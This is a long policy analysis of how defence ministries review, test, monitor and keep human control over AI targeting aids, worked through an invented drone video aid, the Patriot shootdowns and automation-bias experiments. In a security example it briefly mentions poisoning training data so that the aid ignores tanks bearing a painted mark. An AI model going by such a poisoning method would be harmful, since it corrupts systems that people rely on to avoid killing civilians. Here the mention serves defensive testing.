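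According to Basumallik and colleagues, the Senate draft did not directly address the waiver. The looser House draft gave the department a year to update its policy, with procedures to identify which commanders or operators are responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force.

On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiators had agreed, based on the committee's June draft and the version the House passed on 22 July. The bill still needed final votes and the president's signature at that point. The procurement and research titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) include sections on autonomy in uncrewed surface vessels and on deputy directors for operational testing, but none of their section headings mentions human judgment, target-selection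 records or nuclear launch.

That does not show that negotiators dropped the Senate's provisions. The House Armed Services Committee had put both its autonomy policy update and its AI incident reporting programme much later in its own draft, in Title XV, which covers cyberspace. Whether the June provisions survived is unconfirmed, so for now they are best treated as a committee's proposal.

### Does targeting software escape review?

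Critics object that these reviews concentrate on the machine that fires, while software increasingly decides what it fires at. The same code in the video aid gets very different treatment under the American directive depending on where it runs:

| Where the code runs | Legal review | Two senior approvals |
|---|---|---|
| On a plain surveillance drone | Not under this directive | No |
| On an armed drone whose crew approves each target | Yes | No |
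| On an armed drone that can also attack without approval | Yes | Yes, unless exempt or waived |

The difference between the last two rows can be very small in practice. A crew that accepts every flag adds almost nothing to the software's choice, but the weapon is still classed as semi-autonomous. On the surveillance drone, the aid does not even require legal review, although a commander may order an air strike based on its flag.

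The best defence of the present rules is that they leave no gap in the law. Article 57 requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to verify the target whatever software they use, and a commander who trusts the aid blindly may be breaking that rule. But commanders can't test the aid while a vehicle drives away. They need someone to have measured its errors and told them the result beforehand, and a weapons review is a good way to ensure this.

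Another reply is that such software is a "means or method of warfare", which Article 36 also covers. An army has arguably adopted a new method when software flags vehicles as possible targets and operators confirm them. This is a reasonable reading of the treaty, but each state decides for itself what to review, so a ministry that prefers the narrow reading can choose not to review the software.

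Other rules may also cover the aid. Britain's AI directive applies whether or not the aid counts as a weapon. In the United States, the act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. But Basumallik and colleagues note that a "major" system must have at least 500 users a year in the department. The number of users is a poor measure of risk for this purpose, because a targeting aid with forty operators would be left out while a personnel chatbot would easily qualify.

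The practical objection is more serious. Commanders also rely on maps, weather forecasts and spreadsheets, and lawyers who had to review all of them would soon be approving things without reading them. A narrower test would avoid this by requiring review only for software that identifies or ranks possible targets, or that estimates the civilian harm from attacking them. It would cover the video aid but not the weather forecast. The reviewer could reuse the evidence from the ethical risk assessment, so the extra work for each system should be modest. The crew would get a written list of the conditions in which a lawyer had agreed that they could rely on the system.

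## Testing for reliability, and withdrawing systems that fail

Before a lawyer can list the conditions in which a crew may rely on the video aid, somebody has to test it in those conditions. All four sets of principles call for reliable systems, and a team has to turn that requirement into claims that a trial could disprove.

### Reliable, robust and secure

In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence divides its principle of reliability into three properties:

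- **Reliable:** the system does its job within acceptable limits, though its individual outputs may be unpredictable. For the aid, a claim might be that it flags at least 95% of military vehicles and no more than 2% of civilian ones, over desert in daylight.
- **Robust:** the system responds appropriately to inputs outside its design. Over snow, the aid should stop flagging and display a warning.
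- **Secure:** the system resists accidental loss of data, deliberate attack, and weaknesses that arise where it connects to other systems. An attacker might slip mislabelled pictures into the training data, for example, so that the aid ignores any tank with a certain painted mark.

The ministry adds resilience (recovery from failure) and maintainability (how easily engineers can fix and update the software), two related qualities that its published principle leaves out.

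Robustness is probably the hardest of these to test. The ministry concedes that nobody is likely to identify every possible input that the system wasn't designed for. A neural network also produces a score for any picture, and a picture unlike the training data can still score 0.9. The aid may therefore need a separate program that compares each image with the training footage and blocks flags when the two differ too much.

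The right response to a failure also depends on what the system is used for. Engineers distinguish systems that "fail safe", by stopping, from systems that "fail operational", by carrying on with reduced functions. The aid can usually stop, because the operator still has the video, but a ship's missile defence that shut down during an attack would endanger everyone on board.

### Operating conditions in practice

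A system's operating conditions are the circumstances in which its makers designed and tested it to work. The ministry does not expect AI to be reliable outside them, and warns that it can make errors inside them too. Teams must define the conditions and explain them to operators and risk owners. For the aid, the definition might begin like this, with invented details:

| Condition | Inside | On the boundary | Outside |
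|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | Dry desert | Scattered snow | Full snow cover |
| Light | Daylight | The half-hour after sunset | Night |
| Drone's height | 500 to 1,400 metres | 1,500 metres | 3,000 metres |
| Vehicles | Types in the training data | A known type under a tarpaulin | Types missing from the training data |

The ministry requires tests in all three columns. In the first two, testers count how many vehicles the aid flags correctly and wrongly. In the third, they check that the aid behaves safely.

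Teams must also limit the system's behaviour by place, time or function. The aid could switch itself off at sunset or when the drone leaves a mapped area. Building a limit into the software is much better than writing it in a manual. In the earlier example of the two farmers, the limit on snow was written down, but the operator had never seen it.

Teams that buy civilian products for military use must also identify how military conditions differ from civilian ones, which the ministry calls the "military delta", and test for any drop in performance. For example, a delivery robot that works well in a city has never had to deal with people trying to fool it.

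### How many clean trials are enough?

JSP 936 links the strength of the evidence to the cost of failure but does not give numbers. A short calculation shows how expensive strong evidence is. Suppose the aid's cut-off over snow works every time in n independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

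(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Three hundred trials without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the team needs 3,000. At ten trials a day, 300 trials take six working weeks and 3,000 take more than a year. If the system fails once in the 300 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 1.6%, and the team then needs about 475 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%.

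The bound can easily be too low, because 300 frames of the same lorry on the same afternoon are closer to one trial than to 300. It also applies only to the mix of conditions tested. If the team runs 30 trials in each of ten kinds of terrain, the bound is 1% for that mix but about 10% for any one terrain.

Whether a failure rate of up to 1% is acceptable depends on what happens when the system fails. It may be fine for a cut-off that backs up a crew who already know not to fly over snow. For a weapon that will choose its own targets 1,000 times, it allows up to ten wrong choices on average. Some teams won't be able to afford the trials they need. The ministry forbids teams to adopt AI where the uncertainty left after testing presents too much risk.

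### Why most flags can be wrong

The second calculation gives the probability that a vehicle flagged by the aid in use is actually military. In this invented example, the aid scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are military. It detects 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the civilian ones.

- Correct flags: 0.95 × 50 = 47.5, or about 48
- False flags: 0.02 × 9,950 = 199
- Share of flags that are right: 47.5 ÷ 246.5 = 19%

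Only about one flag in five is right, although the software classifies 98% of all the vehicles correctly. (A program that never flagged anything would score 99.5%.) The false flags outnumber the correct ones because there are so many more civilian vehicles to get wrong. With the same software, the share changes dramatically with the traffic:

| Military vehicles per 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
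|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| 50 | 48 | 199 | 19% |
| 5 | 5 | 200 | 2% |

The earlier example of a shift with 300 flags, 30 of them false, would fit an area where about 16% of vehicles are military. If the unit moved to a district with far fewer military vehicles, most flags would be false even if the aid worked as well as before.

The top row shows how a trial can mislead an approver. The ministry notes that developers may need to over-represent rare things in their data so that a model learns to recognise them. That is sensible for training, but if half the vehicles in the test footage are also military, 98% of the flags will be right. Testers can measure detection and false-alarm rates on such footage, but they then have to recalculate the share of correct flags for the traffic the crew will meet.

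The aid is still useful at 19%. It cuts the number of vehicles that need a close look from 10,000 to about 247 and misses only two or three military ones. An approver could reasonably accept it as a way to search, provided nobody treats a flag as enough evidence for an attack.

A second check would help a lot. Suppose another sensor confirms 95% of the military vehicles and only 5% of the civilian ones. About 45 correct flags and ten false ones would remain, so 82% would be right. But this works only if the two checks make different mistakes. A second camera running the same model would probably mistake the same tractors for military vehicles.

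All these figures are for the software alone, and operators add errors of their own.

### Equal to what it replaces

Where AI supplements or replaces an existing method, teams must consider whether the old performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, the ministry suggests that the new system could be "Globally At Least Equivalent" to the old one. It gives the example of route planning, where the risk of failure should be no greater than when people planned the routes.

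This is a good starting point because it stops teams from comparing the aid with a perfect observer. However, an aid with the same error rate as human analysts can do more harm if it checks more vehicles. Suppose analysts used to check 1,000 civilian vehicles a day and wrongly flagged 2% of them, or 20. An aid with the same error rate that scans 10,000 a day will wrongly flag 200. The word "globally" is also risky, since an aid could match the analysts overall while doing much worse on ambulances. The comparison should therefore cover the number of errors per day as well as the rate, and include separate figures for the vehicles that matter most.

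### Why results fail to carry over to combat

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) tells test teams that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Models can be sensitive to small changes in input, and their output depends in complex ways on training data. An engineer who has tested an ordinary radio at 10 and 30 degrees can be fairly confident that it will work at 20. But an AI vision aid that works at noon and at four o'clock might fail at two, when shadows make a trailer look like a gun barrel.

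Terrain is the simplest problem, and more footage can often fix it. Enemy deception is harder, because the 3/n rule assumes that failures occur at random and at a steady rate. An enemy who discovers that branches on the roof hide a vehicle from the aid will put branches on every roof. A weakness that appeared in one of 1,000 test images could then appear in every image the following week.

Testers need realistic deception to find such weaknesses first. In *Test and Evaluation Resources*, the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing (DOT&E) lists what its ranges lack. The list for imitating enemy air defences includes movable replicas of vehicles with the right coatings, camouflage and decoys.

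Simulation can fill some of the gap. DOT&E accepts in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that live testing across all combat scenarios "is simply not feasible", and calls for continuous checks of simulations against physical tests. These checks are especially important for AI. The UK ministry warns that a model may rely on different features of an image than a person would, so simulated footage that looks perfect to a tester could still give misleading results.

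Systems also affect one another. Suppose a second program sends drones to inspect whatever the aid flags. If the aid wrongly flags a field full of tractors, every drone could go there instead of to the road where the enemy convoy is. This could happen even if both programs had passed their own tests, which is why the ministry requires teams to consider failures that spread from one system to another.

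### Testing after updates

Changes to a design can make earlier test results unusable, as happened with the T-7A, a training jet for the US Air Force. Boeing flew hundreds of hours in prototypes, but the Pentagon's top test official said that evaluators could not use those hours to judge the aircraft's effectiveness or suitability because the design had changed so much, according to a February 2025 article on Air & Space Forces Magazine's *test and evaluation* page. The T-7A case did not involve AI, but AI makes this problem more common because the aid's maker could easily send out a new version every month.

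The UK ministry requires teams to test both old and new behaviour after an update. Testing the old behaviour is called regression testing. It matters for neural networks because new training can make a model worse at something it had already learned, which is called "catastrophic forgetting". If an update raised the aid's detection rate in snow from 60% to 90% but lowered it in the desert from 95% to 88%, the average of the two would rise from 77.5% to 89%. A team that checked only the average would miss that the aid had become worse for units in the desert.

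A team can run the basic check on a new version overnight, using stored footage. But if the supplier sees the same footage every month, its engineers may end up tuning the software to it. The ministry requires verification data that is separate from the training and test data, for use by a different team. Some of the verification data should be new each time.

Teams must also show that performance is still satisfactory after a substantial change to the system that hosts the AI, such as a new processor or operating system. A new camera could affect the aid just as much, and the ministry requires teams to analyse any such difference when they move AI from one system to another.

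### Monitoring and incident reports

Once a system is in service, the ministry requires monitoring of its performance and of whether its surroundings are still within its operating conditions. How often this is done depends on the context. The Pentagon has adopted a similar requirement. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that, under an instruction in force since 8 September 2026, Pentagon organisations must verify performance benchmarks before they deploy AI and monitor them continuously afterwards. Software teams must also record the models, versions and main datasets they used to generate or test software.

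Monitoring the aid is difficult because a military vehicle that it misses produces no flag for anyone to check. The crew can count only the false flags that somebody recognises. Random checks of unflagged vehicles would not help much. With the numbers above, the aid misses two or three military vehicles among every 10,000 vehicles, so an analyst who reviewed 500 unflagged ones would most likely find no misses. A better method is to drive some of the unit's own armoured vehicles through the area and count how many the aid flags.

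Incident reports can reveal problems that the counts miss. *Principles into Practice*, a British training tool on AI ethics, includes reporting incidents and malfunctions, and acting on those reports, as part of monitoring. The Australian Department of Defence includes post-incident reviews among its control measures. Neither specifies what a report must contain. A useful report on the aid would record the weather, the commander's decision and the data on the flag.

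Units should report near misses too. On the earlier assumption that one accepted false flag in 1,000 leads to an attack, there are on average 999 harmless mistakes for each wrongful attack. A unit that records them has many chances to notice that its aid mistakes grain trailers for rocket launchers. Other units also need to see these reports, and the Senate committee's proposed repository would have made that possible in the United States.

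People outside the armed forces may notice errors first. The UK Ministry of Defence requires "clearly signposted avenues for redress" where AI may affect human well-being. This requirement could give a farmer a way to report that a drone keeps following the same tractor, although the details of the process are in internal policy.

### The duty to halt

The British duty to halt development or use applies when significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harm is already occurring, or a catastrophic risk is present. A system in operation that behaves outside "acceptable bounds" must come out of use until officials at the appropriate level have reviewed it.

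This is a strong rule, but it works only if the team has set the bounds beforehand. The aid produces false flags every day, and withdrawing it for each one would make it useless. The ministry accepts wrong outputs from some systems if the overall result is acceptable. Without a numerical bound, however, a commander under pressure can always decide that this month's errors are tolerable.

The false-alarm rate can supply one. At 2%, the aid should produce about 199 false flags for every 9,950 civilian vehicles, and chance alone would rarely move that count by more than about 40. If a crew recognises 260, something has very probably changed. A team could therefore write three bounds for the aid:

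- Stop for the rest of the mission if the drone leaves its operating conditions.
- Suspend the aid across the unit if it produces more than 240 false flags for every 9,950 civilian vehicles.
- Suspend that version in every unit if an attack hits a civilian vehicle that it flagged.

The last bound is strict because other units may have the same fault. Some of them could return to the previous version while engineers investigate, provided that version doesn't have the fault. The directive also requires teams to halt a system "in a safe manner", so a unit needs extra analysts or another route ready before it switches the aid off. After a repair, the team has to produce new evidence. If engineers fix the cut-off over snow, the team has to repeat the 300 trials, because the earlier ones tested different software.

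Operators also need a working means of stopping the system, and American rules for buying software do not guarantee that anyone checks for one. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examines a hypothetical targeting program under those rules. The program's manager must follow the defence department's policy on responsible AI, but the rules contain no fixed step to verify that human oversight is technically possible before the program enters its execution phase. A simple remedy would be to test the off switch in the same trials as the rest of the software.

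### What official testers and auditors have found

American auditors have found weaknesses in the testing system itself. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared the defence department's policies with four practices of leading companies, which bring testers in early, test in repeated cycles, use detailed digital models of the product, and collect users' feedback throughout. The policies for software and urgently needed equipment included some of these practices, but those for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely lacked them. The department fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

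A month before GAO published, the Defense Secretary had ordered the department to modernise its test infrastructure and reduce test oversight. GAO did not assess the order's effect. The two aims can be compatible if better equipment replaces paperwork, but DOT&E was already losing staff. GAO reported in June 2026 that the cuts had limited the office's capacity to oversee testing, according to the news site Legis1. The office had 173 weapon programmes on its oversight list in 2025.

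Accounts of the cuts' consequences differ. Legis1 reports that the office's staff warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with unresolved limitations. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that because of the cuts, weapons did arrive with "undocumented shortfalls". The weaker claim is safer to rely on because undocumented shortfalls would be hard for auditors to count. DOT&E plans to study how the cuts have affected expertise across the department. It already says that testers need more skill in software integration and data analysis to measure the performance and risk of AI.

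Oversight of responsible AI has a similar staffing problem. In its October 2026 audit, GAO recommended that the department's chief AI office address its staffing needs in this area and define roles in the forum where officials discuss such problems.

British evidence is more limited, but it also suggests a shortage of people who can do the work. Imperial College London researchers found that skills gaps, unclear guidance and a lack of long-term funding limit the supply of AI assurance for defence and security. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, a 2026 review of JSP 936 by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight difficulties in applying it, including the adequacy of evidence. These gaps are a particular problem for Britain because the ministry relies on test results where it cannot get explanations.

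## Keeping human control effective in use

Tests can show how often the video aid will be wrong, but the operators who check its flags determine how many of those mistakes reach the commander. In the quiet district from the testing example, the aid produces about 48 correct flags and 199 false ones for every 10,000 vehicles. Suppose operators accept all the correct flags. If they catch 80% of the false ones, about 40 get through, and 54% of the flags the commander receives are right. If they are rushed and catch only 40%, about 119 get through and 28% are right, although the unit still complies with a rule that a person must approve every flag.

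### What "meaningful human control" means

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where the campaign group Article 36 promoted it. The principle is that people, rather than computers and their algorithms, should stay in control of decisions about lethal force and so stay morally responsible for them. It won wide support, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what it meant, so they did not know which design rules followed from it.

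Their own theory begins with why being "in the loop" is not enough. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but has no information to judge by and no real alternative. Others have the information but not the mental capacity to respond to it under the circumstances, or they misjudge what the machine can do. A person may also control one part of a process but not another part that is morally more important. For example, the video aid's operator can reject a flag, but someone else set the threshold that produces 247 of them.

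Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt an account of free will by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this account, people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, as long as the actions come from a process that responds to reasons and is the person's own. Some other philosophers hold that responsibility depends on a special human power to escape cause and effect, in which case handing a decision to a machine might always destroy responsibility for it. On Fischer and Ravizza's account it need not, provided that the system meets two conditions:

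- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** the outcome can be traced to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who properly understands the system and their own moral role.

One way to test tracking is to change a morally relevant fact and see whether the outcome changes. If a family sits down beside an armoured vehicle, the aid's score stays the same because it measures only resemblance to the training data. The aid fails this test on its own, and the aid, operator and commander together can pass only if the operator or commander can see the family and has time to act.

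Tracing is easier to satisfy, perhaps too easy. When the borrowed aid failed over snow, an engineer at the company understood the fault but had never heard of the unit in the mountains. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also requires that the person was able to influence the system's behaviour. This stricter test would exclude the engineer and seems better for a defence ministry.

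Other writers have proposed simpler rules. Some argue that NATO's existing targeting procedures preserve enough control, and others argue that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Requiring a decision on each attack would forbid a ship's crew from setting its missile defences to automatic. The two conditions are more flexible than either rule, but they do not define how much control is enough, so a project team still has to decide that.

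### The British, American and Australian wordings

The UK Ministry of Defence treats meaningful human control as the aim and "context-appropriate human involvement" as the means. It expects that teams could modify almost any system, or the wider set of systems around it, to achieve such control. This approach makes sense for the video aid, since the remedy for hasty operators may be a second analyst rather than different software. The risk is that a team checks only for involvement, a test that an operator who accepts all 247 flags would pass without necessarily having meaningful control.

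The US Department of Defense asks for human "judgment" rather than "control". Some supporters of "control" consider "judgment" too passive a word, but it describes weapons such as homing missiles more accurately. The Senate's version of this year's defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, it does not specify what that judgment would involve.

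The Australian Department of Defence has an Accountable Officer choose the "control model" rather than setting a single standard. The model covers how the AI interacts with other machines as well as with people. Examples include direct oversight, human-machine teaming and "Machine-Machine-Teaming". The officer must also make sure that users have training and support in line with the risk. Assigning the choice to an officer makes someone accountable for it, which the other two wordings do not do by themselves. However, the department says that a technology's purpose, capabilities and limitations will guide the choice, and does not mention the operator's workload. An officer could therefore choose direct oversight for the aid without considering how many flags the operator receives in an hour.

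No treaty specifies what meaningful human control of autonomous weapons requires, so each country currently decides for itself. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on these weapons, with the United States and Russia among the opponents. The parties gave a group of experts two years to draft a text but left open whether it would be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

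### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that can track, classify and engage targets largely by itself while a crew supervises. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew fired and killed both airmen. On 2 April another unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system reported a missile that did not exist.

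The British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and the aircraft's identification transponder had probably failed. Training had focused on recognising generic threats and neglected false alarms. The US Defense Science Board later described the Patriot's operating procedures as largely automatic and said its operators had been trained to trust the software.

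The crew in Kuwait had the authority to hold fire, but little else that control requires. They had no good second source to check the classification against and little practice at questioning it. Friendly aircraft also vastly outnumbered enemy missiles, so the system was likely to misclassify one eventually, even if such errors were rare. The video aid is likely to misclassify tractors for the same reason, since they far outnumber real targets.

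More scepticism does not always help, though. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes, whose crew rejected a correct identification from the ship's combat system. A policy therefore has to help operators tell good advice from bad, which depends mostly on design, training and time.

### What a policy can require of the design

The UK Ministry of Defence requires a human-centred design process throughout a system's life. Teams must identify the users, including maintainers and people the system affects, and write human factors requirements with acceptance criteria. Users must take part in tests, including tests of software updates and retrained models. For military equipment, teams must also follow the ministry's established human factors process, although the ministry concedes that this process does not specifically address AI.

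**Dividing the work.** Teams must analyse which functions belong to people and which to the AI, in every mode and at every level of autonomy. For the video aid, the result might look like this:

| Situation | What the aid does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic | Flags vehicles | One operator checks each flag against a second source |
| Heavy traffic | Flags vehicles and shows the length of the queue | A second operator takes half the flags |
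| Second source lost | Marks every flag as unconfirmed | The operator may reject flags but not accept them |
| Snow | Stops flagging and displays a warning | Analysts search the video unaided |

The third row is the one a team would most easily miss, because the aid itself is still working normally.

**Showing uncertainty.** The ministry recommends that models give measures of uncertainty that their users can understand. A score of 0.9 does not meet this standard, because many people will misread it as a 90% chance of being right. In the quiet district, "about one flag in five has been correct here" would be far more useful, and the unit could update the figure from its own records. Where AI supports important or risky decisions, the ministry also recommends that a relevant expert carry out additional checks.

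**Time and workload.** The British directive has no numerical limit, so a team has to work one out. Suppose a proper look takes 30 seconds and flags arrive at random. If looking takes up a share ρ of the operator's time and each look lasts s seconds, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before the operator reaches a flag:

wait = ρs / 2(1 − ρ)

At 60 flags an hour, the wait is 15 seconds. At 100 it is 75 seconds, and at 114 it is nearly five minutes, by which time the vehicle may have driven out of view. An operator with a growing queue will start spending less than 30 seconds on each flag. A cap of 60 flags an hour per operator would prevent this, as long as a second operator is available when traffic exceeds it. Raising the aid's threshold would also shorten the queue, but the aid would miss more military vehicles.

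*Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022) applies the Australian method for ethical AI to a much more ambitious arrangement, an imagined command system modelled on a real research system. In a 2018 exercise, the research system let one operator manage 17 uncrewed vehicles, which would normally need about 68 people. The exercise showed that one person can assign tasks to that many vehicles, but it is much less clear that one person could judge what the vehicles find. If each vehicle produced ten flags an hour, giving every flag a proper look of 30 seconds would take 85 minutes for each hour of operation.

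The research system also had a module that took the operator through nine required steps, based on the law of armed conflict, before releasing a weapon. Steps like these can slow a hasty decision, but operators can also click through them without thinking. Gaetjens and colleagues say that the fastest or most accurate algorithm may not help the decision-maker most, and that a less efficient one that works more like normal human decision-making may sometimes be better.

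The ministry wants training to help users calibrate their trust, which means relying on a system about as much as its performance deserves. Training should include unusual cases that put the team under stress and force it back to older ways of working. Similar practice could have helped the Patriot crews. For the aid's operators, it could mean an afternoon exercise with snow, decoys and a lost data link, followed by an hour with the aid switched off.

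If a defensive weapon fires eight seconds after it alerts the crew, and the crew needs twelve seconds to recognise a friendly aircraft, they will recognise it too late for a stop button to help. Testers should therefore time the whole sequence, from the first sign of trouble until the machine stops. If the sequence is too slow, the weapon needs tighter preset limits on what it may engage.

### Experiments on automation bias

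Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In errors of commission, people follow bad advice, as when an operator accepts the machine's mistaken flag on a tractor. In errors of omission, they miss something because the machine did not flag it.

The largest experiment in a military setting is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with a time limit of ten or seven seconds. In most of these rounds they then received advice, right or wrong at random, from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could change their answer.

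People with a middling background in AI relied on it most. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers over 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. These differences are modest, and changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often correct. But they are a reason to be wary of very short courses, which might lead operators to trust the aid before they know enough to question it.

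Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of rounds analysed | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
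| Followed wrong AI advice when they received it, adjusted estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" correct AI advice, share of rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the most useful for a policy. It counts only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, attitudes to AI and AI background. The cadets were less than half as likely as the civilians to follow the bad advice, and the confidence intervals do not overlap (4.4–12.1% against 15.0–21.3%). The cadets also changed their answers more often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when they heard that it was still in testing (4.6%), while the civilians barely distinguished between the two.

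The last row is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues take it to mean that people reject good advice far more often than they follow bad advice, but the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer, and a cadet who keeps such an answer has not rejected any advice. They describe the analysis as limited to rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. However, 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, so there were only about 524 rounds with AI advice of any kind, and the analysis has 516. The civilian numbers fit the same explanation.

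The study can't show that military training caused the difference. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, they volunteered for a small course bonus, and the two surveys were three years apart, with publicity about AI in between. None of the cadets was a serving operator late in a long shift. The study also did not test errors of omission.

Everyone in both experiments also gave an answer before seeing the advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that this order reduces over-reliance. The video aid's box is already on the screen when the operator looks, so operators see the advice first and could well do worse than the cadets, even with the same training. A team could easily test this by hiding the box for a few seconds while the operator makes a first judgment.

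People make more errors from automation bias when automation is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies, according to a review cited by Kahn and colleagues. Explanations can also increase automation bias, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. By that standard, "turret detected" is a good explanation if the operator can zoom in on the turret, but not if the image is blurred.

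There is less evidence on advice from language models, the systems behind chatbots. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that their believable but wrong outputs may mislead operators. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people made judgements with help from an AI that was usually but not always right, and concludes that it is hard to give such people meaningful help. Having another machine check the AI's advice may not solve the problem. *Trusting the Tool* examines whether language models that look for security flaws in code themselves rely too heavily on a software tool's assurances.

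### Measuring whether control is real

The British duty to monitor performance in service covers the AI. A unit also needs to know how well its people catch the AI's mistakes, and most of the data for this would already be in the aid's logs.

**Override rates** are the easiest to collect and the easiest to misread. The right rate depends on how many flags are false:

| Area | Flags | False flags | Overrides if operators catch every false flag | Overrides if they catch 40% |
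|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet district | 247 | 199 | 81% | 32% |
| Area with many military vehicles | 300 | 30 | 10% | 4% |

An override rate of 10% is ideal in the second area but disastrous in the first. The rate should change sharply when a unit moves between the two. If it stays the same, the operators are probably not checking the system's output.

Planted errors measure control more directly. From time to time, the system shows the operator a recording of a tractor with a false flag and logs the response. This is a practical version of the tracking test because it shows whether a morally important fact changes the outcome. Twenty planted errors are enough to tell a good operator from a hasty one. If the pass mark is 13, an operator who catches 80% of false flags fails about 3% of the time, and one who catches 40% passes about 2% of the time. Detecting a decline from 80% to 70% would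 take more than 100 planted errors.

When a crew accepts planted test footage, the software must remove it before it reaches the commander, or the test could cause an attack. Some of the footage should show real military vehicles, as in the operators' qualifying test. The unit has to change the footage often, because crews will learn to recognise it, and should suspend the tests during an actual fight.

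**Decision times** help to explain the other results. A median of four seconds is a warning sign, although an expert may need no longer to identify an obvious tank. Comparing easy and hard cases is more informative, because operators who are checking carefully should take longer over a blurred shape under a tarpaulin than over a tank in the open. If both take two seconds, approval has probably become a reflex.

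**Audited approvals** can reveal rubber-stamping that the logs can't. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that people record their reasons for agreeing with a machine as well as for disagreeing, and that auditors check a sample of the agreements. Writing reasons for all 247 flags would use up the time the operator needs to examine them. It is more realistic to require a short reason for each accepted flag and fully audit perhaps one in twenty.

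When operators' results get worse, the commanding officer should check workload and shift length before blaming anyone. Operators who expect punishment for missing a planted error will start to reject any doubtful target, including a vehicle waiting in ambush.

### Does checking cost too much time?

Commanders have a serious objection to slowing decisions down. An enemy who decides faster can fire first, and a vehicle that escapes during a second look may kill soldiers the next day. The gains from speed are also large. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven targeting software to match the performance of a 2003 Iraq war cell with twenty people instead of more than two thousand. A ministry that insisted on the old pace would give up most of those gains.

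Most of the time saved comes from faster searching and data transfer, so a proper final look gives up little of it. The video aid has already cut 10,000 vehicles to 247. Suppose a four-second look catches 40% of the false flags and a 30-second look catches 80%. Giving all 247 the longer look takes operators 107 more minutes and stops about 80 more false flags, or roughly 80 seconds of work for each civilian vehicle the commander doesn't have to consider. A second operator could do the extra work without delaying anything. False targets also take up time, since commanders have to examine them, and crews may waste missiles on them.

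The argument from speed is much stronger when missiles are seconds away. In that case, people have to exercise their judgment beforehand, through the limits they set on the weapon. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as structured airspace or the open ocean, but rejects them for close combat on the ground. The Patriot shootdowns happened in the air, so even in an apparently simple environment, a weapon needs tight limits and a crew that has practised spotting false alarms.

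Ramos draws on experience leading a US Army Ranger platoon through a night and day of fighting in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. Ramos authorised fire, the platoon hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The episode supports keeping a person answerable more than it supports relying on human judgment. Ramos's judgment failed, and Ramos accepts that software able to flag contradictions between the reports might have helped, but Ramos immediately acknowledged responsibility for the decision to the commander.

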